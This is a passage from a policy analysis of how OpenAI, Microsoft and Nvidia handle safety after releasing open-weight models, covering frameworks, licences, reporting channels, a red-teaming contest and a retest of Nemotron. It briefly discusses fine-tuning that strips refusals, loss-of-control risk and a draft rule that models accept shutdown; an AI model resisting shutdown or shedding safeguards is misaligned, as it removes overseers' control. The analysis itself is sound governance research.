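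OpenAI also has a fast track for rapidly developing risks of severe harm, for instance when its understanding of a model's safety has changed. OpenAI "can" ask the Safety Advisory Group to treat such a case urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate reaction with the company's leaders. This process could apply to gpt-oss, but no one is obliged to start it.

If OpenAI concluded in 2027 that gpt-oss had High capability after all, it would be too late to meet the framework's requirement for sufficient safeguards before deployment. The framework describes three ways to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm: the model resists misuse, monitoring catches the users, or only trustworthy people have access. The last two require control over access, and OpenAI's study showed that fine-tuning defeats the refusals that the first usually depends on. OpenAI could still publish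 its finding, warn governments or change its plans for later models, but the framework doesn't require any of this for weights that are already public.

The same three conditions make it hard to release the weights of a model that OpenAI already knows to be High. This may be the framework's most important effect on open models. However, ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

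OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by 15 April 2026. The company can complete a review without changing or publishing anything. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after a model named Astra had neared the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) still links to the page for the April 2025 version. A new version could add duties for released weights, but the events that prompted the rewrite concern models that OpenAI controls.

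OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is more explicit about the period after release. It explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable frontier models. It will also update a report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds.

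These clauses probably don't cover gpt-oss, because the document applies only to models that meet legal definitions based largely on training computation. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the H100's rated peak for this kind of work, training used about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

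The document's incident response plan is broader. OpenAI may learn of incidents from users, regulators, the press or a review of activity "on- or off-platform", which could include activity on downloaded copies. OpenAI promises to investigate and fix incidents "as appropriate". If an incident involved gpt-oss, it would first have to decide which fixes were still possible.

### A usage policy of two sentences

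OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss consists of two sentences. One expresses the company's hope that people will use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and the other has users agree to comply with all applicable law. The policy contains no list of forbidden uses, no address for reporting misuse, and no warning that anyone's access could be ended.

The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss, like Gemma 4's, gives the developer no power to end the licence over misuse. OpenAI might argue that someone who used gpt-oss in a crime had broken the agreement, but neither document gives OpenAI a specific remedy. Meta can at least terminate a Llama user's licence, and Google can do the same for older Gemma models.

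Like Google, OpenAI probably gave up little protection against serious attackers. The short policy also avoids most of the conflict that Chae and colleagues describe between Apache 2.0 and restrictions on use, because people have to obey the law whatever they agreed to. But a company that reserves no power to respond to violations has less reason to look for them.

OpenAI has few direct ways to detect misuse of gpt-oss because, according to its help page, it does not offer the models through its API or ChatGPT. Launch partners such as Azure, AWS and Together AI may see requests that OpenAI cannot, but OpenAI does not promise to collect reports of misuse from them. It could instead study misuse of o4-mini, a hosted model with similar abilities. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of indirect evidence.

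### What OpenAI did afterwards

In its launch post, OpenAI announced a public contest with a $500,000 prize fund for finding new safety problems in its open models. It promised that after the contest it would "publish a report and open-source an evaluation data set based on validated findings". This is OpenAI's most specific promise about what it would do after release.

The contest focused on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, and submissions closed on 26 August 2025. Holistic AI, one of the winners, reports that more than 600 teams took part and that the judges chose ten top submissions. The winning teams presented their work at a closing workshop, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by ndurner, a participant.

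It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the rest of its promise. Some participants have published their own findings, but OpenAI's report and dataset are not easy to find. They may be published somewhere obscure, so OpenAI has not necessarily broken its promise. Even a complete report would do little to change the released models, because OpenAI did not promise to fix the flaws the teams found.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that sort content according to a policy the developer supplies. OpenAI had not promised these models in the gpt-oss launch post or model card. Developers can use them to filter the inputs and outputs of their own products, including products built on gpt-oss. In one internal test, a model had to apply several policies to the same content and get every label right. OpenAI reports that the larger safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of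 the time, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 43.2% for the hosted gpt-5-thinking. These results are good for the models' size, but a filter that makes this many mistakes needs other safeguards as well.

OpenAI decided not to repeat the malicious fine-tuning study for the new safeguard models. It explains that it made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case work "cross applies". This is reasonable, since an attacker would gain little by starting from the safeguard models instead of the originals. It also follows the *Preparedness Framework*, under which a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below High normally needs no additional safety measures. But OpenAI could use the same reasoning to apply the August 2025 result to any number of similar models, however much attackers' methods improve in the meantime.

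OpenAI did not promise a successor when it launched gpt-oss. It lists no open-weight model among its releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026, a period in which Meta released the weights of two models. The table shows what OpenAI did promise on each of the six questions.

| Promise | Who acts? | What do they watch or test? | What is the trigger? | What action follows? | By when? | What public trace? | Reaches downloaded copies? |
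|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before weights are released (framework, April 2025) | Specified | Partly | Specified | Partly | Specified | Partly | Future releases only |
| Reassessing evaluations (framework, 3.1) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| Reviewing safeguards (framework, 4.2) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | On paper |
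| Yearly framework review (framework, appendix B) | Partly | Specified | Specified | Partly | Specified | Partly | Indirectly |
| Estimating attackers' costs (model card, August 2025) | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Yes |
| Contest report and dataset (launch post, August 2025) | Specified | Partly | Specified | Specified | Partly | Specified | Yes, but without a fix |
| Incident response (governance framework, May 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Possibly |
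| Six-monthly decision on reports (governance framework) | Partly | Partly | Specified | Partly | Specified | Absent | Probably not gpt-oss |

OpenAI's duty to test before releasing weights is rated "partly" for public trace because OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for major deployments, but may summarise or redact them. An outsider could notice if OpenAI released the weights of a new frontier model without publishing any of this. For a smaller model, OpenAI could justify the omission by saying that the model had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

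## What does Microsoft promise about its open models?

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft promises to retest its most advanced models at least every six months. Meta, Google and OpenAI set no comparable deadline for testing models they have already released. But Microsoft's promise almost certainly leaves out Phi, the family of small language models that it publishes for download. The documents that do apply to Phi, its model cards and a standard software licence, commit Microsoft to very little.

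Microsoft has published two versions of the framework, dated February 2025 and February 2026. Neither sets rules for publishing weights, and each mentions open-weight models only once, as part of the baseline for judging marginal risk. In the security section, Microsoft assumes that it "operates the infrastructure on which its models will be trained and deployed", which is not true when someone runs a Phi model on their own laptop.

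### Five tracked capabilities, three with thresholds

In version 1, Microsoft tracked three capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with highly disruptive cyberattacks; and the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. In 2026 it added loss of control (where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model) and harmful manipulation of behaviour or beliefs at scale.

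Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical on each of the original three. For example, a model is high risk for weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon. The two additions have no thresholds yet. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for them, so the measures that follow from a high rating can't yet apply to them.

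Those measures are hard to reconcile with open release. Microsoft's examples of security requirements for a high-risk model include encrypting the weights and limiting access to core researchers and the safety and security teams. These requirements depend on the model's rating before mitigation, so on a strict reading Microsoft could not publish the weights of any model rated high, however well it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Google allows itself an exception when it thinks the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks, but Microsoft has no such clause. Microsoft does say it will tailor security to how it makes a model available, which might let it argue for a release.

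Microsoft also promises to fine-tune a model during its assessment to bring out the capability it is testing, using resources that match those of the attackers it anticipates. This is the right test for open weights. The rating after mitigation may be less reliable, because a model counts as low risk for weapons if it "does not respond" to the relevant queries, and the framework doesn't require Microsoft to check whether the model still refuses after someone fine-tunes it.

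### Is Phi a covered model?

Microsoft tests models in two stages. The first, which it calls a leading indicator assessment, uses general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model shows "frontier capabilities" on these, Microsoft carries out a deeper assessment of the tracked capabilities themselves.

Under version 1, Microsoft ran the first stage on any model that it was optimising for frontier capabilities, that it otherwise expected to have them, or that took more than 10²⁶ operations to pre-train. In 2026 it replaced these tests with legal definitions, and it now assesses models that fall under frontier-model requirements in laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act.

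Phi-4 is far below these limits. Microsoft released this 14-billion-parameter model in December 2024 and trained it on roughly ten trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and less than a hundredth of California's 10²⁶. A model this size would need about 120 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. Phi-4 also probably would not have met version 1's capability test, which required a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one area or better than frontier performance in most of them.

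An advantage of the legal definitions is that Microsoft did not write them and cannot quietly change them. But they depend heavily on computation, and a distilled model can be more capable than its training computation suggests. Version 1 required Microsoft to test such a model if it expected the model to have frontier capabilities, but the 2026 version no longer includes that rule. Meta's second framework handles distilled models better because it kept a capability test.

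A model that Microsoft fine-tunes can also come into scope, but only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used for the original model. In April 2025, Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, its retrained version of DeepSeek R1. That model almost certainly falls below the threshold, because such retraining usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation.

Models outside the framework still fall under Microsoft's general AI governance programme. In its report under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says that its Responsible AI Standard and related policies set out the requirements for evaluating and mitigating risks. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* has about two pages on "post-release mapping, measuring, and managing" and about eight on the decision to release. Microsoft therefore has a process for the period after release, but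 in its own framework it describes the programme only as bringing overall risk to "an appropriate level", and gives no date by which it would reassess a released Phi model.

### The six-month deadline that Microsoft dropped

In Version 1, Microsoft promised to repeat both the general benchmarks and the deeper assessment at least every six months for models in scope. In 2026 it kept the deadline for the benchmarks but dropped it for the deeper assessment, which it now repeats only if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile".

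Microsoft does not state this in its change log, where it writes that it is "adjusting the cadence" of deeper assessments to match emerging industry standards. This omission helps explain why Zhu found so few of the framework's material changes in Microsoft's own account.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a deep assessment with specialist fine-tuning is expensive and repeating it on the same weights every six months may reveal little. The benchmarks could provide a warning at lower cost, and Microsoft says they are meant to track progress in fine-tuning and in the tools that people connect to models.

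I would not expect this alarm to go off for an ageing open model, however.

What counts as a "frontier capability" changes as models improve. Version 1 defined frontier capabilities by comparison with the best existing models, and the 2026 version uses the term without defining it. An old model falls further behind the frontier each year, even if better tools have made it more useful to an attacker. The benchmarks also change, because Microsoft only uses ones on which the best models typically score below 70%, so results from different years may be hard to compare.

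The rule on material changes could matter more for open weights. One of Microsoft's two examples of a material change is "the ability to fine-tune the model", which people gain when a company publishes weights. If Microsoft had assessed a hosted model in depth and later released its weights, it would have to assess the model again. The other example is significant fine-tuning that might affect a tracked capability, but Microsoft doesn't specify whose fine-tuning counts. If outsiders' fine-tuning does, a dangerous modified version of an open model could require a new assessment, though Microsoft doesn't promise to look for such versions.

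Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, reports that Microsoft plans to license the weights of its in-house MAI models to companies for use only in Azure, its cloud. These would not be open-weight models, since Microsoft would still run the servers and could cut off a customer. But if a covered MAI model has already had a deep assessment, letting customers adapt its weights looks like a material change.

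Microsoft signed an open letter with Meta, Nvidia and more than 20 other companies calling for a strong American open ecosystem. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* treats the company's support for open models as a way to sell cloud services. Keeping the weights in Azure fits that criticism, but whatever the motive, it also makes most of the framework's promises much easier to keep.

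### Incidents and reports from outsiders

Microsoft strengthened its response clause in 2026. In version 1, it offered channels for reporting concerns and promised remediation "as appropriate". It now says that when "we or others" identify a serious incident that may threaten public safety or national security, it investigates, applies mitigations, reviews what happened and reports to authorities and affected customers as appropriate.

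The words "or others" are useful for open weights because outsiders are more likely than Microsoft to notice how someone uses a downloaded copy. People who are not customers can also use the channels. But Microsoft doesn't promise to answer reports or publish its findings, and people who have downloaded a model may not count as "impacted customers". Microsoft also presents all this as one of several "examples" of mitigations, so it does not clearly commit to it for every model.

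Microsoft's monitoring mostly covers hosted models. Microsoft describes it as abuse monitoring in line with its Product Terms, which govern its services. The *Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* binds customers of those services, but not people who download Phi and run it themselves.

Microsoft promises that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. For an open model, it could keep this promise only by taking down the official download and holding back a successor.

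### What power the MIT licence leaves

Microsoft publishes Phi-4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change, sell and pass on the material, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The licence disclaims all warranties and liability.

Phi-4's licence has no list of forbidden uses and no clause for ending it over misuse. Someone who uses the model to write fraudulent emails may be breaking the law, but they are not breaching the licence. The powers Microsoft does keep have little to do with safety. It could object if someone redistributed Phi-4 without the required notice, and because it keeps its trademarks, it could also act against someone who passed off a modified model as an official one.

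The Phi-4 model card mainly advises developers, for example to add safeguards for their own product and check that it complies with the law. It accurately describes Phi-4 as a static model trained on a fixed dataset, which gives users no reason to expect a repaired version.

Microsoft can still withdraw a model from its own services. The wiki article *MAI (Microsoft)* on systems-analysis.ru reports that the company retired the hosted version of an MIT-licensed model on 27 February 2026, while the weights stayed on Hugging Face. This seems to have been a routine retirement rather than a response to misuse, but withdrawing a hosted version for safety reasons would not by itself remove the weights either.

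### WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

Microsoft has twice withdrawn open releases for safety reasons. In April 2024, a research team at the company published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took down the weights and code within about a day. The team apologised and explained that it had missed a toxicity test required by Microsoft's release process. It said it would finish the test and republish the models as soon as possible.

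By then other people had copied the weights, and they soon put them back online. The team does not seem to have officially re-released the models. It had publicly promised to bring them back "as soon as possible", so anyone could see that the promise remained unfulfilled, although it had no deadline.

The framework did not require the withdrawal, since Microsoft published version 1 ten months later. It probably wouldn't require one today either, because toxic language is not a tracked capability and fine-tuning WizardLM-2 from other companies' models is unlikely to have used a third of the computation that originally went into those models. The team broke an internal rule, which the public learned of only because the team admitted the mistake.

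VibeVoice is a better test of whether Microsoft keeps a written promise. Microsoft released this text-to-speech model in August 2025 under the MIT licence. The model card described it as a research tool and listed imitating someone's voice without consent as out of scope. Microsoft gave an email address for reports and promised to update the repository with appropriate mitigations if it received reports of undesired behaviour or found problems itself. The card also mentioned logging usage requests in hashed form to detect abuse, and publishing statistics every quarter.

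In early September Microsoft disabled the code repository. It said people had used the tool in ways that did not match its stated purpose, and that the repository would stay closed until Microsoft was confident such use was no longer possible. No developer could meet that standard for weights that people already have. Microsoft later reopened the repository without the original text-to-speech code and added other speech models. Copies of the original continued to circulate.

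Microsoft closed the repository and announced that it had done so, although none of its documents clearly required the closure. The model card's promise arguably required Microsoft to do something, but not to close the repository. It covered undesired behaviour, which might mean faults in the model rather than misuse by people, and it let Microsoft choose the mitigation. The users in question had not broken the MIT licence, because it does not restrict what the model is used for. Microsoft's framework was in force but did not cover this kind of speech model.

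| Promise | Who acts? | What do they watch or test? | What is the trigger? | What action follows? | By when? | What public trace? | Reaches downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly benchmarks (framework, February 2026) | Partly | Partly | Specified | Partly | Specified | Absent | Only if covered |
| Deeper reassessment (framework, February 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Only if covered |
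| Incident response (framework, February 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Only if covered |
| Pausing deployment (framework, February 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Specified | Absent | Absent | Future downloads only |
| Yearly framework discussion (framework, February 2026) | Partly | Specified | Specified | Partly | Specified | Partly | Indirectly |
| Acting on reports (VibeVoice card, August 2025) | Specified | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Specified | Future downloads only |
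| Quarterly abuse statistics (VibeVoice card, August 2025) | Partly | Partly | Specified | Specified | Specified | Specified | Doubtful |

Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk rating and relevant evaluations, but the promise appears in a passage about the decision to deploy. It would probably cover a new assessment made before Microsoft released the weights of a hosted model. It doesn't clearly cover the benchmarks that Microsoft repeats every six months, so outsiders could not tell if Microsoft skipped a round.

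Microsoft had previously promised this discussion every six months rather than yearly. It must publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, but only Microsoft knows when it adopted them. Microsoft has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (MLex, *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models*, 2025).

### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft's AI division opened a public consultation on a draft code for its MAI models with the post *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It sets out how the models should behave, and its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026).

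Microsoft's draft code for the behaviour of models could affect its open models, because the company can train a behaviour into the weights before it releases them. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that one of the draft's rules requires models to accept shutdown. A code about how models behave is not the obvious place for a promise about what Microsoft will do after publishing weights.

That rule depends on an operator who can order the shutdown. Microsoft can do so in Azure, but only the person running a downloaded copy can shut that copy down. A model that always accepts shutdown will therefore keep working for a criminal who doesn't want to turn it off. The rule would help if an open model acted against its user's wishes, at least until someone fine-tuned the model to stop accepting shutdown.

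## What does Nvidia promise about Nemotron and its other open models?

Nvidia seems to apply its risk process to every AI product it makes, including open-weight models that aren't among its best. In this respect it goes further than Google and Microsoft. But its promises about released models contain no deadlines, and most of them describe what Nvidia could do rather than what it will do. Its older licences gave it unusual powers over people who had already downloaded a model, but the newer ones don't.

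The company, better known for its chips, publishes the Nemotron language models and more specialised models for uses such as robotics, driving and biology.

### A definition that few models could meet

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's process in a version that applies from August 2025. It states that Nvidia is not currently developing any frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Seoul commitments also cover models that match the most advanced ones, so a Nemotron model could equal the best in the world without being "frontier" in Nvidia's sense.

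Nvidia has since become more ambitious. Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the company wants the new family to challenge the top open models. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy" on tasks for AI agents. That is a marketing claim. The best open models still trail the best closed ones, so Nemotron 4 could beat every open rival and still fall outside the definition.

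Nvidia's clearest promise about withholding weights depends on this definition. If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia "will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel". It does not say what would end the restriction. It names four hazards to look for in such models (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination) but sets no level of capability at which it would refuse to publish the weights.

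### How Nvidia scores risk

Nvidia gives each product a model risk (MR) score from 1 to 5 in a preliminary assessment. It rates the product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the score. At MR5, an independent body such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee must approve a detailed assessment, while at MR4 the head of the business unit must do so. At lower scores, engineers document their own results, with periodic reviews at MR3.

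Text generation alone scores MR2, but a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" scores MR5. Read literally, the scale should put a general-purpose Nemotron model at MR4 or MR5. Nvidia can lower a score from MR5 to MR4 by testing a model under well-defined conditions and then technically restricting it to them. The restriction can work on a server, but people who download the weights may be able to remove it.

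A specialised model can pose serious risks, but the definition of a frontier model covers only general-purpose ones. That excludes CodonFM 5B, Nvidia's open biology model for designing treatments. The model's use in healthcare would probably put it at MR3, a level that doesn't require a senior manager's approval.

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64, using this formula:

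Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2. Hazards score higher if they last longer, develop faster, or are harder to detect and predict.

The formula leaves out how many people a hazard would harm, and it gives rare disasters modest scores. A very unlikely hazard that is permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random scores 16 (1 × 4 × 4). A highly likely hazard with middling values for everything else gets the same score (4 × 2 × 2). The formula is therefore poorly suited to open weights, where the main worry is rare but severe misuse. Nvidia plans to test frontier models against extreme scenarios separately, and it considers relative scores more useful than exact ones. But it publishes no score above which it would hold back a model.

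In an example from Simkin and colleagues, a filter for toxic prompts, a limit on the rate of requests, and an invisible watermark in the output reduce a disinformation hazard's score from 49 to 5. The formula can't produce a score of 49, so the numbers are presumably just illustrative. None of the three safeguards would reliably apply to a downloaded copy, so its risk would be much closer to the original score than to 5.

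### What happens after release

Nvidia acknowledges that it has "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" when people can download a model. Many of the measures it lists still assume the model is hosted, including API keys, identity checks on heavy users, caps on requests, and classifiers that block unsafe queries.

Nvidia writes that its response to detected misuse "can involve" returning to an earlier version of a model or discontinuing it. Removing the model from the market or deleting it "can be considered" as a last resort, so Nvidia could consider these steps, reject them and still comply with the wording.

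The reassessment clause suits open weights better. Nvidia periodically reviews its risk assessments and repeats them when a product crosses "pre-defined thresholds". It gives four examples: the technology matures, someone significantly modifies a component, operating conditions change, or a hazard occurs with high severity or frequency. All of these can happen after a download, some without any change to the weights. But Nvidia does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell when it has to repeat an assessment.

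Nvidia has useful tools for keeping this promise. It built its list of hazards partly from public incident databases, which can include incidents involving downloaded models. It also supports Garak, a public program that tests language models against known attacks, and runs it on models before release. Volunteers keep adding new attacks, so Nvidia could rerun Garak on its own copy of an old model and find weaknesses the first test missed, but it doesn't promise to do so.

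If a reassessment raises a product's MR score, stricter approval "should" apply before Nvidia releases the latest version. This is a realistic response because Nvidia can't recall the previous version, but it doesn't warn people already using that version.

They might learn of the result from the model card, because Nvidia writes that it stores "all relevant data" from its risk evaluation there. This is one of its easier promises to check, since anyone can open a card and look for the scores. In its card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released on 11 August 2026, Nvidia (2026) gives no MR score or hazard scores under "Ethical Considerations" but refers readers to separate tabs for safety and security, explainability, bias and privacy. Even if the scores were missing from every tab, Nvidia could reply that it did not consider them relevant.

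### The licence that could end by itself

Nvidia had its own Open Model License by June 2024 (Nvidia, 2024). Later versions contained two powers that the licences for Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Phi-4 lack, but Nvidia has since removed both from its standard terms.

| Licence | If a user disables a guardrail | If Nvidia updates the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Open Model License, 28 April 2025 | The licence ends automatically | The user must comply or stop using the model |
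| Open Model License, 24 October 2025 | The licence ends automatically, unless the user has a substantially similar guardrail suited to the use | The user must comply or stop using the model |
| Open Model Agreement, 2 April 2026 | No consequence | No provision |

The April 2025 wording was very strict because it covered any act that reduced "the efficacy of" a guardrail in the model, and Nvidia made no exception for substitute guardrails. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a company could have lost its licence while adapting the model for a harmless product. The exception Nvidia added in October helps such companies but also makes a breach harder to prove.

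To enforce the October clause, Nvidia would have to know who had the copy, what they had disabled, and whether their replacement was good enough for their use. It might learn this about a business that describes its product publicly, but rarely about a private copy. A modified version posted online is easier to spot, but people who download it could argue that they had not disabled anything themselves.

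The termination is automatic, so Nvidia doesn't have to send a letter or make a decision. This makes the clause strict as written, but the termination leaves no public trace. A user's licence could end without either side noticing, and the model would keep working. Nvidia would still have to go to court, or persuade a hosting company to act, before the termination had much practical effect.

Users had to accept new terms, but Nvidia could update the licence only to comply with legal and regulatory requirements, so a newly discovered danger would not by itself justify an update. The agreement also doesn't require Nvidia to notify users. Someone who downloaded a model in 2025 and never returned to the website would probably not hear about the new terms.

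Nvidia appears to have begun dropping these powers with a separate licence for Nemotron, dated 15 December 2025. __JockY__ noted in a forum post that the guardrail clause was gone. Nvidia's *Open Model Agreement* (2026) makes the licence irrevocable, except for users who sue over patents or copyright.

Nvidia releases recent Nemotron models under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models. Nvidia (2026) released Nemotron 3 Ultra under it on 4 June, and Lightning followed in August. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of another recent model, has the same licence. The old guardrail rule is now only advice in the Lightning card, where Nvidia "advise[s] against" circumventing guardrails without a substantially similar replacement.

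The change makes sense for a model that Nvidia presents mainly as a starting point for customisation. But Nvidia's risk assessment still lists licence bans on certain applications as a way to reduce risk. The April 2026 agreement has no list of prohibited uses, although users must comply with export and sanctions laws. Nvidia sets stricter terms in its separate Community Model License, including a ban on bypassing guardrails, but has chosen not to use them for its newest Nemotron models.

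### Reporting a dangerous model and reporting a software flaw

The Lightning card has a single link where users can report model quality problems, risks, security vulnerabilities and "NVIDIA AI Concerns". In that notice, Nvidia doesn't promise a response time, a public log of reports or changes to later models. Microsoft did at least promise to act on reports about VibeVoice.

Nvidia's process for ordinary software flaws is easier for outsiders to follow. The company publishes dated security bulletins that identify a flaw, the affected versions and the update that fixes it. Outsiders can see which problems Nvidia has acknowledged and fixed, but not how many reports it rejected or left unanswered.

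Simkin and colleagues propose using these bulletins to notify other developers of AI hazards "in cases of severe risk". This would be useful for open weights because a public warning can reach hosting companies and businesses that Nvidia doesn't know are using a model. They could then add a filter or switch to another version. But Nvidia doesn't define severe risk, and it describes what a warning would make possible without clearly promising to issue one.

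The table applies the six questions to Nvidia's main clauses, including the older licence terms. "Partly" under the first question means Nvidia names no specific team.

| Clause | Who acts? | What do they watch or test? | What is the trigger? | What action follows? | By when? | What public trace? | Reaches downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating risk assessments (August 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Yes, by testing Nvidia's copy |
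| Restricting weights (August 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Specified | Partly | Absent | No, only unreleased frontier models |
| Withdrawing a model (August 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | No, only the official download |
| Warning developers (August 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Specified | Absent | Specified | Yes, if users read it |
| Recording risk data in model cards (August 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Specified | Absent | Specified | Yes |
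| Ending a licence over guardrails (October 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Specified | Specified | Absent | On paper, for models under that licence |
| Updating licence terms (October 2025) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Specified | Absent | Specified | On paper, for models under that licence |
| Reporting link (Lightning card, August 2026) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes |
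| Reviewing the risk framework (August 2025) | Partly | Specified | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Indirectly |

Nvidia promises to review and update its framework "regularly" but gives no date that outsiders could check. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all promise to review theirs at least once a year.

### A retest by a partner

Nvidia does not appear to have published a reassessment of any model it has released. The closest example comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), published on 1 December, describes testing two released Nemotron models and then training them further to fix weaknesses.

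One test used FORTRESS, a set of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless lookalikes. The table shows Lightning's risk score on the dangerous prompts, where lower is better. Users can choose whether the model reasons before answering.

| Lightning's setting | As released | After Scale AI's training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Reasoning off | 56.4 | 38.1 |

The extra training helped, but with reasoning on it also raised the score for refusing harmless prompts from 8.0% to 12.5%. The user's choice of setting mattered more than the training, since the improved model with reasoning off did worse than the original with reasoning on. Nvidia could keep reasoning on when it runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can turn it off.

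Scale AI also trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. The training raised its refusal rate on these requests from 8% to 59%, and the model still completed 99.8% of similar but lawful tasks. The training took 27 processor-hours and cost about $186. This low cost helps businesses that want a safer model, but it also suggests that someone could cheaply train a model to be less safe. Scale AI does not report testing for that.

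This is a retest of released weights, with published results from before and after the extra training. It measures how the models respond to requests, not how much they could help an attacker who had removed their refusals, so it doesn't reassess whether Nvidia should have released the models.

On the same day, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that draws on its work with Microsoft. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026), it combines shared definitions of risk, tests, and training methods for reducing the risks found in testing. Businesses can test a model, train it further and test it again. Cisco contributed tools that include ways to trace where a model came from, which might help Nvidia recognise modified copies of its own models.

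Nvidia offers businesses the tools to manage the models they use. Its announcement does not commit the company to running the tests on its own older models. A bank could use the tools to find a serious weakness in Nemotron, fix its own copy and tell nobody, while everyone else kept using the original.

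## Does any law turn these promises into duties?

California law penalises the largest AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. European law imposes duties after release regardless of what a company has promised. Both laws apply these rules only to models that are very capable or were trained with very large amounts of computing power, so they don't cover many of the open-weight models the five companies have released.

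### California's penalty for breaking a framework

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived text of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting its developer's later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. All five companies exceed that threshold.

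Most of the duties apply to individual frontier models, so Google's Gemini models could make Google a large frontier developer without bringing Gemma under the law. By the estimates in earlier sections, gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4 are both well below the limit.

It is less clear whether the Act covers Muse Spark Open. The model uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb Meta would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations, far more than developers typically report. But reinforcement learning may have added a lot of computation that the rule leaves out, so the model could still be covered. California's lawmakers recognized this kind of gap, writing in the Act's findings that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

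If a model is covered, publishing its weights counts as deploying it, because the definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying". By the time of release, the developer must publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk. A model card can serve as this report, so Meta could lawfully publish a card for Muse Spark Open first and a full report later, provided the card contained those summaries.

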